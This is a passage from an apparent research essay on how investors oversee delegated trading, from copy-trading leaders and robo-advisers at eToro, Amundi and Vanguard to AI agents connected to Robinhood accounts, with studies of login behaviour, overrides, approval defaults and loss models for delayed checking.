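None of these platform studies recorded when copiers logged in, which pages they opened or whether they read a leader's trades. The eToro records show when copying began and ended, and the TraderWagon and Bybit data show how many copiers each portfolio had. Any conclusion about monitoring must therefore be inferred from people's decisions to stay or leave.

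On eToro, copiers followed an average of 2.26 leaders at a time, and most rarely changed them. Joseph and colleagues also studied which leaders people dropped, but only among copiers who followed more than ten at once. They scored each leader with a formula like the one for new choices, in which popularity counts most. About half of the dropped leaders were among the copier's three lowest scorers. These copiers seem to have dropped unpopular leaders more readily than popular ones, but they were not typical of copiers on eToro.

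People who changed leaders more often earned better returns, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that platforms should make it easier to revise choices. They also found that a leader's past returns did not predict later ones, so it is unclear why switching would help. Frequent switchers may have been more experienced, or may have left their money with each leader for less time. Switching also does not prove that a copier was monitoring the leader, since the copier might have switched after studying the trades or because a new name had appeared at the top of the ranking.

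The end of a copying relationship is also ambiguous because the copier may not be the one who ended it. A stop-loss can end it while the copier is asleep, and on TraderWagon a leader could end it by closing the portfolio.

Money flows give a rough indication of how investors respond to poor results. In Röder and Walter's data, returns made little difference to flows except among the top performers. If investors had been monitoring returns closely and leaving bad portfolios, flows should also have varied with returns among the worst performers. Some investors may have noticed their poor returns and stayed anyway, hoping to recover their losses.

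The leaders in Doering and colleagues' sample made between 11 and 19 trades a week on average, depending on the platform. A copier who followed two such leaders and reviewed every trade would have had 22 to 38 to check each week. At a minute each, that is roughly half an hour, a substantial amount of time for someone who invested $500 and chose copying to save effort.

Copiers would also have had to check often. On Bybit, leaders who reach Gold, the highest level, can have up to 2,000 copiers. Kawai and colleagues tracked Gold portfolios after their promotion. Some began to fall in the ranking within two days, and most collapsed about six days later. Copiers typically made money for about a week before their profits plunged. In the worst quarter of portfolios, copiers' combined losses passed $15,000 within ten days. The user in the earlier example, who checks once a week and catches half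 of all problems, would take two weeks on average to notice.

### How leaders behave with an audience

The available evidence suggests that leaders show a stronger *disposition effect* when copiers watch them closely, although such scrutiny might be expected to keep them disciplined. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long.

Pelster and Romero Gonzalez (2016), in *Social media interactions and biases in investment decisions*, found that traders were less likely to close a trade when it had many followers and more likely to add money to it, especially when the trade was losing. A later eToro study by Pelster and Hofmann, which Apesteguia and colleagues cite, found that traders with copiers were more prone to the disposition effect. Leaders may be reluctant to close a losing trade because doing so means admitting a mistake in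 front of an audience.

In *The side effect of scrutinising traders in social trading platforms* (LSE Business Review, 2017), Glaser and Risius analysed more than 400,000 trades by 178 leaders on ZuluTrade. A larger share of the trades that leaders closed were profitable on days after followers had put in more money. They think leaders were taking profits too early in order to please new followers, who were likely to be watching, and conclude that close monitoring can harm investors.

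The study used new money as a sign of attention and did not directly measure whether anyone was watching. New money tends to arrive after good results, when a leader may have more winning trades to close. If the study's interpretation is still correct, oversight that relies on the share of winning trades could make matters worse. A leader can raise that share by closing every small gain and leaving the losses open, and a copier who checked only that number would see an improvement.

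## Robo-advice that waits for the client's approval

Some robo-advisers wait for the user's approval before making a trade, so users can refuse it in advance, which people who copy a leader's trades cannot do. Two studies, one in India and one in France, found that people logged in more after they took up such a service. They may have been logging in to oversee the tool, but there are other possible explanations.

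### One click in India

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied Portfolio Optimizer, a tool that a large Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015 and offered to clients for free. The figures here come from their 2018 working paper.

The tool loads the client's shares from their account and looks for the mix with the highest *Sharpe ratio*, a measure of return per unit of risk:

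Sharpe ratio = (expected return − risk-free return) / volatility

The tool uses three years of daily prices to estimate how much each stock moves and how closely the stocks move together. Combining stocks that move independently lowers a portfolio's volatility. For example, if two such stocks each have a volatility of 20%, a portfolio split equally between them has a volatility of about 14%. If their expected returns are the same, the Sharpe ratio rises by about 41%. The client can also let the tool consider up to 15 heavily traded stocks chosen by the brokerage.

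Three years is a short record, so the tool moderates its more extreme estimates. The researchers still warn that the estimates may be unstable and that the tool probably favors stocks that have recently risen a lot. A client who knew this might have good reason to refuse a proposal.

The client sees a chart comparing the risk and expected return of the current portfolio with those of the proposed one, and can then place all the necessary orders with one click. D'Acunto and colleagues note in their slides that clients can experiment with alternatives first and execute whichever they choose. However, clients set their own target for risk or return in fewer than 5% of cases, and the median user ran the tool only once.

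The researchers think it matters a great deal that clients can approve all the trades with a single click. A client who has to approve a human adviser's trades one by one may worry about each stock and do nothing. In an early draft, the researchers point out that very few investors in earlier research had followed unbiased advice, possibly because acting on it was too complicated. But a client who approves 20 trades at once may miss one they would have refused on its own.

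The study compared each user's account in the month before they first ran the tool with the month after. The effects depended on how many stocks the person already held. People with one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and the volatility of their portfolios fell the most. Returns relative to the market improved for investors who had held fewer than about five stocks, although one month is a very short time to judge returns.

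People with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, probably because the tool recommended selling all their shares in some stocks. Their portfolios became a little less volatile. They also traded more and paid higher fees, but didn't earn better returns. Across all users, monthly fees rose by 155 rupees, or about 15%.

Users also showed less of the disposition effect. Before using the tool, they sold a larger share of their winning positions than of their losing ones, by about two percentage points. With the tool, this gap shrank by 0.6 points, or roughly 30%. They also became about a quarter less likely to single out their best-performing stocks for sale, but their tendency to buy stocks that had just risen hardly changed. Some of this improvement may be mechanical, since trades that the tool proposes should not reflect the user's biases, so it doesn't show that users learned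 to make better decisions on their own.

Users had logged in on about 10 days in the month before they ran the tool. In the month after, they logged in on 0.85 more days on average, and login days rose whether users had held few stocks or many.

### The phone calls

People who chose to use the tool were already unusually active. Over the whole period they logged in 658 times on average, compared with 433 for other clients. Comparing each person with their own past removes differences between people that stay constant over time, but it can't rule out that some people decided to trade more and then picked up the tool to get ideas, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

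To address this, the researchers used records of phone calls. On certain days, the brokerage asked its human advisers to call clients and promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed an adviser's call that same day. The second group excluded anyone who used the tool in the following 30 days.

Login days rose by 1.01 more among those who answered and used the tool, and the disposition effect again fell, but volatility no longer showed any sign of falling. The number of stocks held still rose for people who had held few and fell for those who had held many, though the average change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

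In *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"* (2018), Li An, an economist who discussed the study at a conference, doubted that missed calls were random, because people may ignore a broker's call when they don't want advice. The comparison also leaves out clients who answered the phone but declined to try the tool, so the first group contains only people who were willing to try it. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who did not would have removed this second source of selection, but not the one An describes.

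The call itself might also have prompted people to look at their accounts. The researchers doubt that this explains the results, because advisers often called clients about other things.

### Proposals and alerts in France

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser that keeps making proposals after the user signs up. It operates in employee savings plans run by Amundi, a French asset manager where Brière works. Employees in these plans receive a sum each year to divide among funds their employer has selected. The money stays in the plan for five years or until retirement, but employees can move it between funds for free. From August 2017, employees could pay to use the robo-adviser if their employer offered it.

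The tool asks about the user's age, investment horizon, financial knowledge and attitude to risk. It then displays a proposed mix of funds next to the current one. If the user accepts, the tool makes the changes and treats the new mix as the target. The user can still move the money elsewhere the next day. According to *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), an earlier version of the study, the service ends if the user rejects this first proposal.

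Market movements then push the portfolio away from its target. The tool sends an email when the gap becomes too large for at least one type of fund:

alert if |current share − target share| > threshold

The tool applies a similar test to the portfolio's overall risk. The thresholds are confidential, but if the one for shares were 10 percentage points, a user with a target of 40% would receive an email alert suggesting that they log in once a rising market had pushed shares above 50% of the portfolio. When the user logs in, the tool proposes trades that would restore the target and carries them out if the user accepts.

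A user who does nothing gets one more email the following month. After that the alerts stop, even if the portfolio stays off target. Subscribers received alerts in 8.6% of months, or about once a year.

The researchers mainly compared subscribers with people who had started signing up and then declined. Subscribers made 0.09 more changes to their allocation each month, a large increase on an average of 0.05. Almost all the extra changes came from the tool's proposals, and the number that people made on their own did not clearly change.

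Subscribers' returns rose by 2.6 percentage points a year relative to those of decliners. Part of the gain came from holding more in shares, as the average proportion rose by three percentage points from 22%. Subscribers gained 1.2 points relative to decliners who already held nearly the mix that the tool had proposed to them. This comparison isolates the effect of later rebalancing, which accounted for almost half of the total gain.

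They also calculated that if the tool had carried out every proposal immediately, subscribers' returns would have been only 0.054 percentage points a year higher, or about €19 on the average holding of €34,811. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller figure, 0.025 points.) But the effect varied widely. The 5% of users who lost most by keeping control gave up at least 2.9 points a year, while the 5% who gained most were at least 1.3 points better off. The small average loss doesn't show that people considered the proposals carefully, since someone who ignored emails at random might have lost just as little.

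### Why did people log in more?

French subscribers logged in 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of about one, and spent an extra 3.9 minutes a month on the site. Excluding the month when they signed up, the increase in logins was half as large, at 0.14.

In the earlier version of the study, the effect was strongest just after sign-up and faded, at least temporarily, after about three months. The French login records end in November 2018, 15 months after the service began, and the Indian comparison covers a single month after adoption, so neither study can show whether people formed a lasting habit.

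Subscribers may have been becoming more interested in their investments anyway. Before the French service existed, future subscribers logged in 0.81 times a month and future decliners 0.89 times, while people who later ignored the offer logged in only 0.30 times. People who showed interest in robo-advice were therefore already more attentive than those who ignored it. But subscribers had not been more attentive than decliners, and the trends in the two groups' logins did not differ significantly over the six months before sign-up.

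This makes a gradual rise in interest an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a sudden one. For example, someone might resolve in March to take their savings seriously, sign up that month and log in more from then on. Brière and Bianchi addressed this by comparing all employees whose employers offered the service, whether or not they signed up, with employees whose employers did not. An employee's resolution should not affect what the employer offers. The effects were in the same direction but much smaller, as expected when only 1.3% of the people in the comparison had subscribed. Differences between the firms could still have contributed to the results.

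The Indian study is weaker on this point because its before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a sudden rise in interest, and the phone calls only partly solve that problem.

Another possibility is that the tool prompted people to check their portfolios. The evidence for this in France is good because the timing of alerts depends on market movements and a fixed rule, not on the user's mood. In months with an alert, subscribers logged in 0.31 more times than expected from decliners whose portfolios had drifted as far, and their chance of rebalancing was about 30 percentage points higher.

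Brière and Bianchi also compared subscribers just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups' portfolios were almost equally far from the target, but only the first group received an email. That group ended up 1.3 percentage points closer to its target share of equities. A general rise in subscribers' interest would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain the difference.

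Alerts were too rare to account for most of the extra logins, though. If they came in 8.6% of months and each added 0.31 logins, they would have added about 0.027 logins a month on average, roughly a fifth of the 0.14 extra logins that remained after the month of sign-up.

The Indian tool probably gave people a different reason to return. They had just made a batch of trades, often in stocks they had never owned, and may have wanted to see how these were doing. One extra day of checking the new stocks per user would have produced the whole increase. An suggests that excitement about a new tool may explain some of the changes, and doubts that they would last.

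Users may also have been supervising the tools, although neither tool could trade without approval, so users had little to catch between proposals. They might have wanted to check that orders had gone through correctly or that the target still suited them. French subscribers did not make more changes of their own, as they probably would have if they had often found something to correct, but they may have checked carefully and found nothing wrong. Bianchi and Brière report how many pages people opened but not which ones, so their results don't show whether people were checking carefully or glancing at their balance.

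Prompting and the work of signing up therefore each explain part of the increase in France. Supervision might explain some of the rest, but neither study provides direct evidence that it does.

### Did users review the proposals?

Refusals should be better evidence of oversight. In France, 92% of the 189,918 people who began signing up did not subscribe, but some of them may have abandoned the questionnaire or objected to the fee rather than rejected a proposal they had studied.

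People were more likely to subscribe when the proposed portfolio differed more from the one they held, especially if it was riskier. If the proposed share of equities exceeded the current one by an extra 27 percentage points, the chance of subscribing rose by 4.3 points, from an average of 7%. The researchers suggest that investors did not want to pay for a service that would barely change their portfolios. This pattern means that they compared the two portfolios before deciding, though not necessarily that they judged the risk well.

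In the data available for the earlier version of the study, no subscriber cancelled the service, but subscribers rebalanced in only about 44% of the months in which they received an alert. In the other months, they may have considered the proposal and refused it, put off the decision or never opened the email.

Most clients who did nothing after an alert seem not to have logged in to look at the proposal. An alert led to about 0.31 extra logins and raised the chance of rebalancing by 0.30. If many people had logged in because of the email, read the proposal and then refused it, logins should have risen noticeably more than rebalancing did. This comparison is rough, because the login records cover a shorter period and people who would have logged in anyway could also have refused.

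People rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. When share prices have fallen, restoring the target usually means buying more shares, which users may have been afraid to do. Or they may have avoided their accounts, like the Vanguard investors who logged in less after bad days. The login records end before the 2020 crash, so they are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In an interview, *Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025), Bianchi calls the alerts "attention triggers" but worries that they work less well in downturns, when disciplined rebalancing matters most.

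When subscribers did rebalance, they followed the tool's recommendation about 85% of the time. The other 15% of the time they made a different change, which is the clearest sign in either study that some users exercised their own judgement. Men were slightly more likely than women to act on an alert and slightly less likely to do what the tool recommended.

The 85% figure probably overstates how often people accepted a proposal after an alert. It covers every month in which a subscriber rebalanced, and the study's numbers imply that about half of those months had no alert. In some of the months without an alert, subscribers may have been accepting their first proposal, which counts as following the tool by definition. Even if the 85% did apply to alerts, users would have carried out the proposal that month after only about 37% of them (0.44 × 0.85).

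D'Acunto and colleagues do not report how often Indian users accepted a proposal, but changes in their holdings give some indication. Among users with one or two stocks, about 38% held more stocks a month later, 5% held fewer, and 57% held the same number. A diversification tool would usually have recommended more stocks to them, so many probably did not carry out its proposal. Others may have replaced one stock with another, or run the tool without the brokerage's additional stocks.

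Approval was therefore far from automatic in France, and probably in India too. But users who ignore half of all proposals may still accept the rest without reading them. The French proposals would be especially easy to approve this way, because they usually restored a mix that the user had already chosen. A careful user would also accept most of them, so acceptance alone doesn't show whether users read them. Neither study planted bad proposals to test whether users would catch them.

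## Robo-advisers that trade without asking

A robo-adviser with discretion trades unless the client acts to stop it, whereas the French and Indian tools traded only if the client acted. The best-documented example of a robo-adviser with discretion is Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service, a hybrid in which software manages the portfolio and human advisers talk to the clients. It managed $115 billion in early 2019.

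### How clients hand over control

A new client tells Vanguard their goals, risk tolerance and how long they plan to invest. According to *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024), the software then produces a plan with a cash-flow forecast, the probability of reaching goals such as a secure retirement, and a recommended portfolio. It also puts the client on one of five "glide paths", which set the mix of investments over time. A human adviser explains the plan. An earlier version of the study, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), reports that the adviser can adjust the plan within set limits if the client wants changes.

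Once the client accepts, the service trades automatically. It reviews each account every quarter and trades if the portfolio has moved far enough from its target.

Many investors decline before the service makes any trades. Of the 319,147 who showed some interest, 31% joined. Among those who began enrolling, 39% joined. Everyone who completed enrolment let the service put its portfolio in place. Clients can still, in effect, override the service later by asking their adviser to change a position. Rossi and Utkus could not observe these requests and report only anecdotally that they are uncommon.

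The 2020 version covers 82,526 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard and joined the robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. The 2024 version describes the portfolios of the 55,202 who stayed for at least six months, which leaves out those who quit soonest. This smaller group had an average age of 64 and a median portfolio of $407,652, so they may not behave like younger people with small accounts. Of the two researchers, Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant to the company.

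### What changed in the accounts

| | Month before joining | Six months after joining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund holdings in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund holdings in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Average yearly cost of funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The funds became cheaper, but the service charges up to 0.30% a year. At these average costs, a client with $400,000 invested would have paid about $920 a year before joining and $1,600 afterwards.

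Clients took less risk for almost the same expected return. The expected yearly return above the risk-free rate fell from 3.22% to 3.03%, while volatility fell from 9.29% to 7.82%. The average Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, rose by 16%. The expected returns are estimated from how the holdings tend to move with world share prices, not from what clients earned.

People chose whether to join, so the researchers call their results descriptive. But the software fairly clearly caused the changes in holdings, since it placed the trades.

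### How often clients looked

The study also uses login days to measure attention. In the month the service took over, clients logged in on five more days than before. The increase shrank to two days the next month and then to about one. After six months, login days began to drop below their old level. By the 35th month they were down by 1.5 a month, a large fall compared with the average of 4.3 login days a month among people without the service. This last figure covers a small part of the sample, because only the earliest clients had been enrolled that long.

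Time on the website fell sooner. Clients spent an extra 90 minutes on it in the first month and no extra time two months later. They eventually spent about 30 minutes less per month than before they joined, a saving that Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $430 a year.

Logins through the phone app stayed above their old level, while logins from computers fell. Rossi and Utkus think clients first tried to understand what the software was doing, then came to trust it and just checked their balance quickly. That is plausible, but a client who no longer places trades has less use for the full website anyway.

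The Indian study found more logins in the month after people adopted a tool, but that increase may have been temporary. Rossi and Utkus also found an increase in the first month, but logins later fell. The Indian tool worked differently, so its users' logins may not have fallen.

*Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that logins at a German bank rose from 26.6 to 45.9 a month after clients joined a robo-adviser. These clients chose among the proposed funds themselves, and many also used the bank for everyday payments. The figures are simple before-and-after averages, so they are weak evidence that clients were checking the robo-adviser.

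### Human advisers and the decision to leave

Fewer than 5% of Vanguard's clients left the service each year. After four years, almost 90% of clients with $1 million to $5 million were still enrolled, compared with 76% of those with $500,000 or less. Only the wealthier clients had their own human adviser, but wealth itself could also have affected who stayed.

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) uses a better method to study the advisers. Its data cover a large US hybrid service, apparently the same one, from 2014 to 2018. The service matched each new client with an adviser based on who was free for the first call and how many clients each adviser already had, so the match was close to random. Clients of different advisers had similar portfolios beforehand, with only small differences in age, sex and time as a customer.

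For each client, the researchers classified the adviser by the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed, so that the client's own departure could not affect the rating. After three years, 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of those with a low-retention adviser. The choice of adviser had no significant effect on portfolios or returns.

Losses widened the gap. The table shows the chance that a client would quit in a given month.

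| | Average return since joining was positive | Average return since joining was negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-retention adviser | 0.33% | 0.43% |
| Low-retention adviser | 0.44% | 0.62% |

High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others, mostly in meetings the adviser had arranged. Low-retention advisers gave clients more time after markets fell, when it may have been too late to reassure them.

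Clients of low-retention advisers spent about 16% more time on the service's website, and their logins rose more in falling markets. This could mean they were supervising the software more closely, or that nobody had explained it to them.

### Withdrawals in March 2020

Clients of a leading French robo-adviser can only deposit money, withdraw it, or change their risk profile on a scale from 1 to 10. The company handles all the trading. In *Good old lockdown*, Boulu-Reshef and Jones report how clients moved money in and out during the 2020 crash.

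| 2020 | Withdrawals | Amount withdrawn | Unscheduled deposits | Amount deposited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| February | 74 | €0.9 million | 2,529 | €9.9 million |
| March | 141 | €2.5 million | 3,785 | €10.2 million |
| April | 66 | €0.7 million | 2,963 | €7.3 million |

Withdrawals nearly doubled in March and fell back in April, but unscheduled deposits also rose by half. Even in the worst month, clients put in far more than they took out. The service collected 4,721 regular monthly deposits that March, so the 141 withdrawals probably came from a small minority of clients. The totals do not show that existing clients were calm, because the service was growing quickly and new clients' first payments count as deposits.

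Some people may have withdrawn money because they feared further losses, and others because the lockdown had cut their income. Boulu-Reshef and Jones do not analyse the withdrawals further because there were so few, and they leave changes of risk profile to another study.

*Judge me on my losers* found that robo-adviser users on one online platform lost significantly less during the crash than similar investors who did not use the robo-adviser. They kept their advantage in the recovery that began in late March, according to the Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks*. This evidence is about returns, but it suggests that some clients would have been worse off if they had taken back control.

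### Overrides in an experiment

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, could observe overrides directly. In 2022 they had 742 people in the UK each invest £50 of experimental money over ten weeks, then paid 100 of them, chosen at random, the final value of their portfolios. One group invested alone, another received recommendations from software, and a third had the software invest for them unless they overrode it. The software based its decisions on each person's attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured with a choice between lotteries.

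Participants with the automatic software visited the site most often. In the final week, 56% of them did so, compared with 42% of those who received recommendations and 36% of those who invested alone. About two-thirds of the visitors in the automatic group were checking the portfolio or confirming the software's choice, and the rest had come to change that choice. These results do not contradict the slow decline at Vanguard, because everyone received weekly reminders and the experiment lasted only ten weeks.

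The overrides were often mistakes. In about 10% of weeks, people with the automatic software replaced its portfolio with one that suited their own attitude to risk less well. Some bought an asset, D, that nobody should have wanted. Each week one of three outcomes occurred, with equal probability:

| £100 invested in | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asset D | £120 | £120 | £36 |
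| A mix of the other three assets | £123 | £123 | £42 |

The mix was 40% in a cash-like asset and 30% in each of two risky ones, and it beat asset D every time. But compared with any one of the other assets, D paid more in two outcomes out of three. One participant wrote to the researchers that D was clearly the most attractive choice, so they would be overruling the bot.

The researchers expressed the cost of poor choices as a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum a person would value as much as a risky portfolio. Compared with following the software throughout, people in the automatic group lost an average of £2.55, those with recommendations lost £5.37, and those who invested alone lost £10.00. The software's portfolio was the best one by design, so overriding it could not help. The experiment therefore shows what unnecessary overrides cost, but not whether people would catch software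 that was making real mistakes.

After a week in which all the risky assets lost money, participants in the automatic group also moved further from the software's portfolio, while those who only received recommendations showed no clear reaction. Participants knew the outcomes were random. A bad week was therefore no evidence about the software, and at least some overrides were responses to bad luck.

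### Do people give up on algorithms too quickly?

*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey concluded in a 2015 paper, cited by Lambrecht and colleagues, that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. If investors behave this way, they will abandon a robo-adviser after an error they would forgive in a human manager.

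Other experiments found the opposite. Logg and colleagues (2019) found signs that people appreciate algorithms, and Holzmeister and colleagues (2022) found investors more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. Germann and Merkle (2022), who also studied delegated investing, found no strong evidence in either direction. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what the experiments tested, because a person can willingly choose an algorithm at the start and still lose patience with it after a loss.

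An earlier version of the hybrid-service study, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), interpreted departures using a model in which clients dislike dealing with an algorithm and doubt its ability. The 2025 version is more cautious and notes that good advisers might retain clients just as well if humans chose the portfolios. The service's records included no comparison group with human-managed portfolios, so the researchers could not test whether clients left the algorithm faster than they would have left human managers.

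Dietvorst and colleagues found in a 2018 paper that people will use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. But Bianchi warns in his interview with the Toulouse School of Economics that human interference may also make a robo-adviser less effective. The overrides in the UK experiment are an example.

### Is leaving a form of oversight?

Leaving a delegate stops it from doing any more harm, but doesn't necessarily show that the client judged it correctly.

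Advisers were randomly assigned, and clients with the same software and similar returns left at different rates because they had talked to different advisers. This is good evidence that departures depend on more than the software's quality. The better advisers may have given clients more accurate information, in which case some who left had misjudged the service.

A loss is also weak evidence that a portfolio of this kind is unsound. If returns follow a bell curve with the expected return of 3.03% and volatility of 7.82% for Vanguard's clients, a sound portfolio would do worse than cash in about 35% of years and 46% of months. A client who left after every bad month would rarely stay with any delegate for long.

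Greig and colleagues model how much a sensible client should learn from one result. Suppose the client's initial confidence in the service is worth *N* years of performance data. After one more year, their estimate of its yearly advantage over the alternative should become:

new estimate = old estimate + (actual result − old estimate) / (*N* + 1)

The researchers estimate that *N* is about 20 for clients of high-retention advisers and 12 for the others. If the service did 10 percentage points worse than expected one year, the first group would lower its estimate by about 0.5 points and the second by 0.8, so neither should change its mind much. The model does not show that the clients' initial confidence was justified, and an adviser could also persuade them to stay with a bad service.

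Some clients do seem to leave after careful thought. In exit surveys, 29% of those who left said they wanted to manage their own money and 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of high-retention advisers were more likely to cite cost, which is a sensible reason to leave if the service is not worth its fee. Rossi and Utkus also found that people who had paid high fund fees before joining, and so had more to gain, were slightly less likely to quit.

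A client who said they could tolerate a 20% fall may lose sleep when one happens and realize they overestimated their tolerance for risk. Moving to a lower-risk portfolio would then correct a bad setting, even if the software had followed its instructions perfectly. Withdrawal records do not show whether a client was correcting such a setting, panicking, or responding to a real error.

### Why stable rules make inattention cheaper

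A client who stops watching a robo-adviser loses less protection if its behaviour is easy to predict. Greig and colleagues found that the market's return and the share of a client's account held in equities together explained over 75% of the variation in clients' monthly returns. A client who checked that share at the start would already know most of what was likely to happen to the account. But the top-ranked leader in the Heidelberg experiment switched assets between rounds, so copiers could not rely on what they had seen earlier.

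Trading less often also limits how many faulty trades an agent makes before the client notices an error. If a client has a 50% chance of noticing an error each day they log in, a fall from 4.3 to 2.8 login days a month would raise the average time to notice it from 14 days to nearly 22. An agent that made 20 faulty trades a day would make about 150 more during the added delay. One that reviewed the account quarterly would probably make no more, although a single faulty rebalancing of a whole portfolio could be costly.

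Stable rules don't help a client whose portfolio was unsuitable from the start or has since become so. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models a client whose risk profile changes with personal circumstances, market returns and the economy, so the robo-adviser has to keep interacting with the client to stay up to date.

The company can also change the rules. Vanguard's service used index mutual funds during the study, but by 2019 it was putting clients into exchange-traded funds. That change may have been harmless, but a client who checked the account only at enrolment would not have known. Clients also depend on the company to follow the rules it has described, which is partly why regulators supervise robo-advisers.

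## Brokerage accounts opened to AI agents

A robo-adviser is fairly predictable even when unwatched because it follows stable rules, which AI agents lack. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, a US brokerage app with about 28 million customers, started letting customers connect these agents to their accounts. Robinhood (2026) announced two products that day, one for trading shares and one for credit card purchases.

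Almost everything known about how people use these products comes from Robinhood. The company has described its controls in detail but published very little about what customers do with them.

### Connecting an agent

At first, customers had to use their own agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT. They connected it to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. A service that supports MCP offers the agent *tools*, which are requests the agent can send. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from the product's first weeks. Most fetch information, such as share prices or past orders. The others simulate an order, place one, or cancel an open one.

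One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one stock and 80% in another. Suppose the account holds $500 of each. The agent would request the holdings and current prices, work out that it must sell $300 of the first stock and buy $300 of the second, and send the two orders. It could also simulate the orders first and check for warnings. Robinhood carries out each request, but the agent's software chooses which requests to make and in what order.

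Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that users must already have an ordinary Robinhood account in good standing. They must connect the agent on a desktop computer. When they do, Robinhood prompts them to open a separate "agentic account", and they move some money into it. The agent can trade only in that account, but it can read all the user's other Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, holdings and past orders.

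This wide access lets the agent consider the user's other holdings and notice, for example, that they already own a lot of technology shares. Although the separate account protects the user's money, it doesn't protect their privacy, because the data also goes to the AI company behind the agent, and that company's terms then govern it.

Restricting the agent to a separate account also limits what it can fix. In one of Robinhood's launch examples, a long-term investor has an agent find where their portfolio is too concentrated and rebalance it. If the excess shares are in the investor's main account, the agent can't sell them. The investor would have to place those orders personally, or move more money into the agent's account and risk the agent losing it.

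### Watching the agent and stopping it

Robinhood sends users a push notification whenever the agent makes a trade, so they don't have to remember to log in to learn of trades. The app also shows a live feed of the agent's activity and the account's profit or loss.

But the notification comes after the trade, and only if there is one. If an agent misreads an instruction to sell a share when it falls by 10%, and does nothing, the user gets no notification, just as if the share had never fallen that far.

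Robinhood users can disconnect the agent at any time with one tap. Robinhood describes this as a way to pause trading and does not mention selling anything the agent has bought. A user who disconnects an agent after a string of bad purchases would still have to decide what to do with the shares. In copy trading, by contrast, the platform closes the copied positions when a copier leaves a leader.

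The company also says its support staff can resolve disputes by comparing what a user asked for with what the agent did. It isn't clear how they would do this with an outside agent, since the user types the instructions into another company's software. Someone also has to notice a problem and complain before staff make the comparison.

### When an agent can trade without confirmation

Robinhood promised in its launch announcement that agents would show users the details of an order before placing it "when appropriate". According to its support pages, users can review what the agent is about to do, but an agent told to act without asking can place trades without confirmation. Whether trades in an account require confirmation can therefore change from one day to the next, depending on the user's instructions to the agent.

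"Show me every order before you send it" clearly requires confirmation, and "buy without asking me" clearly gives the agent discretion. But "look after the account while I'm on holiday" could mean either, and the agent has to interpret it. A standing instruction can also commit more money than the user expects. In another of Robinhood's examples, the user tells the agent to buy $100 of a share every time the price drops by at least 2% in a day. Ten such days would use up a $1,000 account, though the user had only thought about spending $100.

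It also matters whether the broker or the agent's software enforces the pause for the user's approval. Robinhood's early list of tools has separate requests for simulating and placing an order, with no indication that an agent must simulate an order before placing it. Any pause seems to have depended on the agent. Robinhood has since begun adding its own approvals for outside agents, but Finder reported in November that some customers still did not have them.

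In late September Robinhood introduced agents that customers can set up inside its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the user named an agent, chose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gave the agent instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares. Users can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts writes that users can choose to turn on trade approval, but according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, it is on by default, and users review each trade before the agent places it.

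When a user pays no attention, the default approval setting determines whether the agent trades. If the agent needs approval, it does nothing, as with the French savers who ignored their robo-adviser's emails. Otherwise it keeps trading, as Vanguard's robo-adviser does. Ignoring an in-app agent that needs approval is therefore fairly safe unless it has already bought something the user ought to sell.

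This default may be hard to combine with Loops, a feature that lets an agent work continuously or on a schedule. Roberts describes Loops as part of the September release, while Robinhood lists them as coming soon. One suggested use is an overnight strategy that will "look for opportunities while you sleep". A sleeping user can't approve trades, so either the proposals wait until morning, when prices may have changed, or the user turns approvals off.

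### A limit that works without attention

Approvals, notifications and the disconnect button all need the user to do something. The limit set by a ring-fenced account doesn't.

The earlier model of delayed checking can show how much this is worth. Suppose again that an agent makes 20 faulty trades a day at $5 each, losing $100 a day, and that a user who checks weekly takes 14 days on average to notice. If *L* is the loss per day, *D* is the average delay in days and *B* is the money in the account, then:

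expected loss = *L* × *D* × (1 − e^(−*B* / (*L* × *D*)))

The part in the outer brackets is the probability that the user notices before the money runs out. With $1,000 in the account, it is about 51%.

| Money in the account | Expected loss with weekly checks | With fortnightly checks | With no checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $715 | $841 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,399 | $2,721 | $10,000 |

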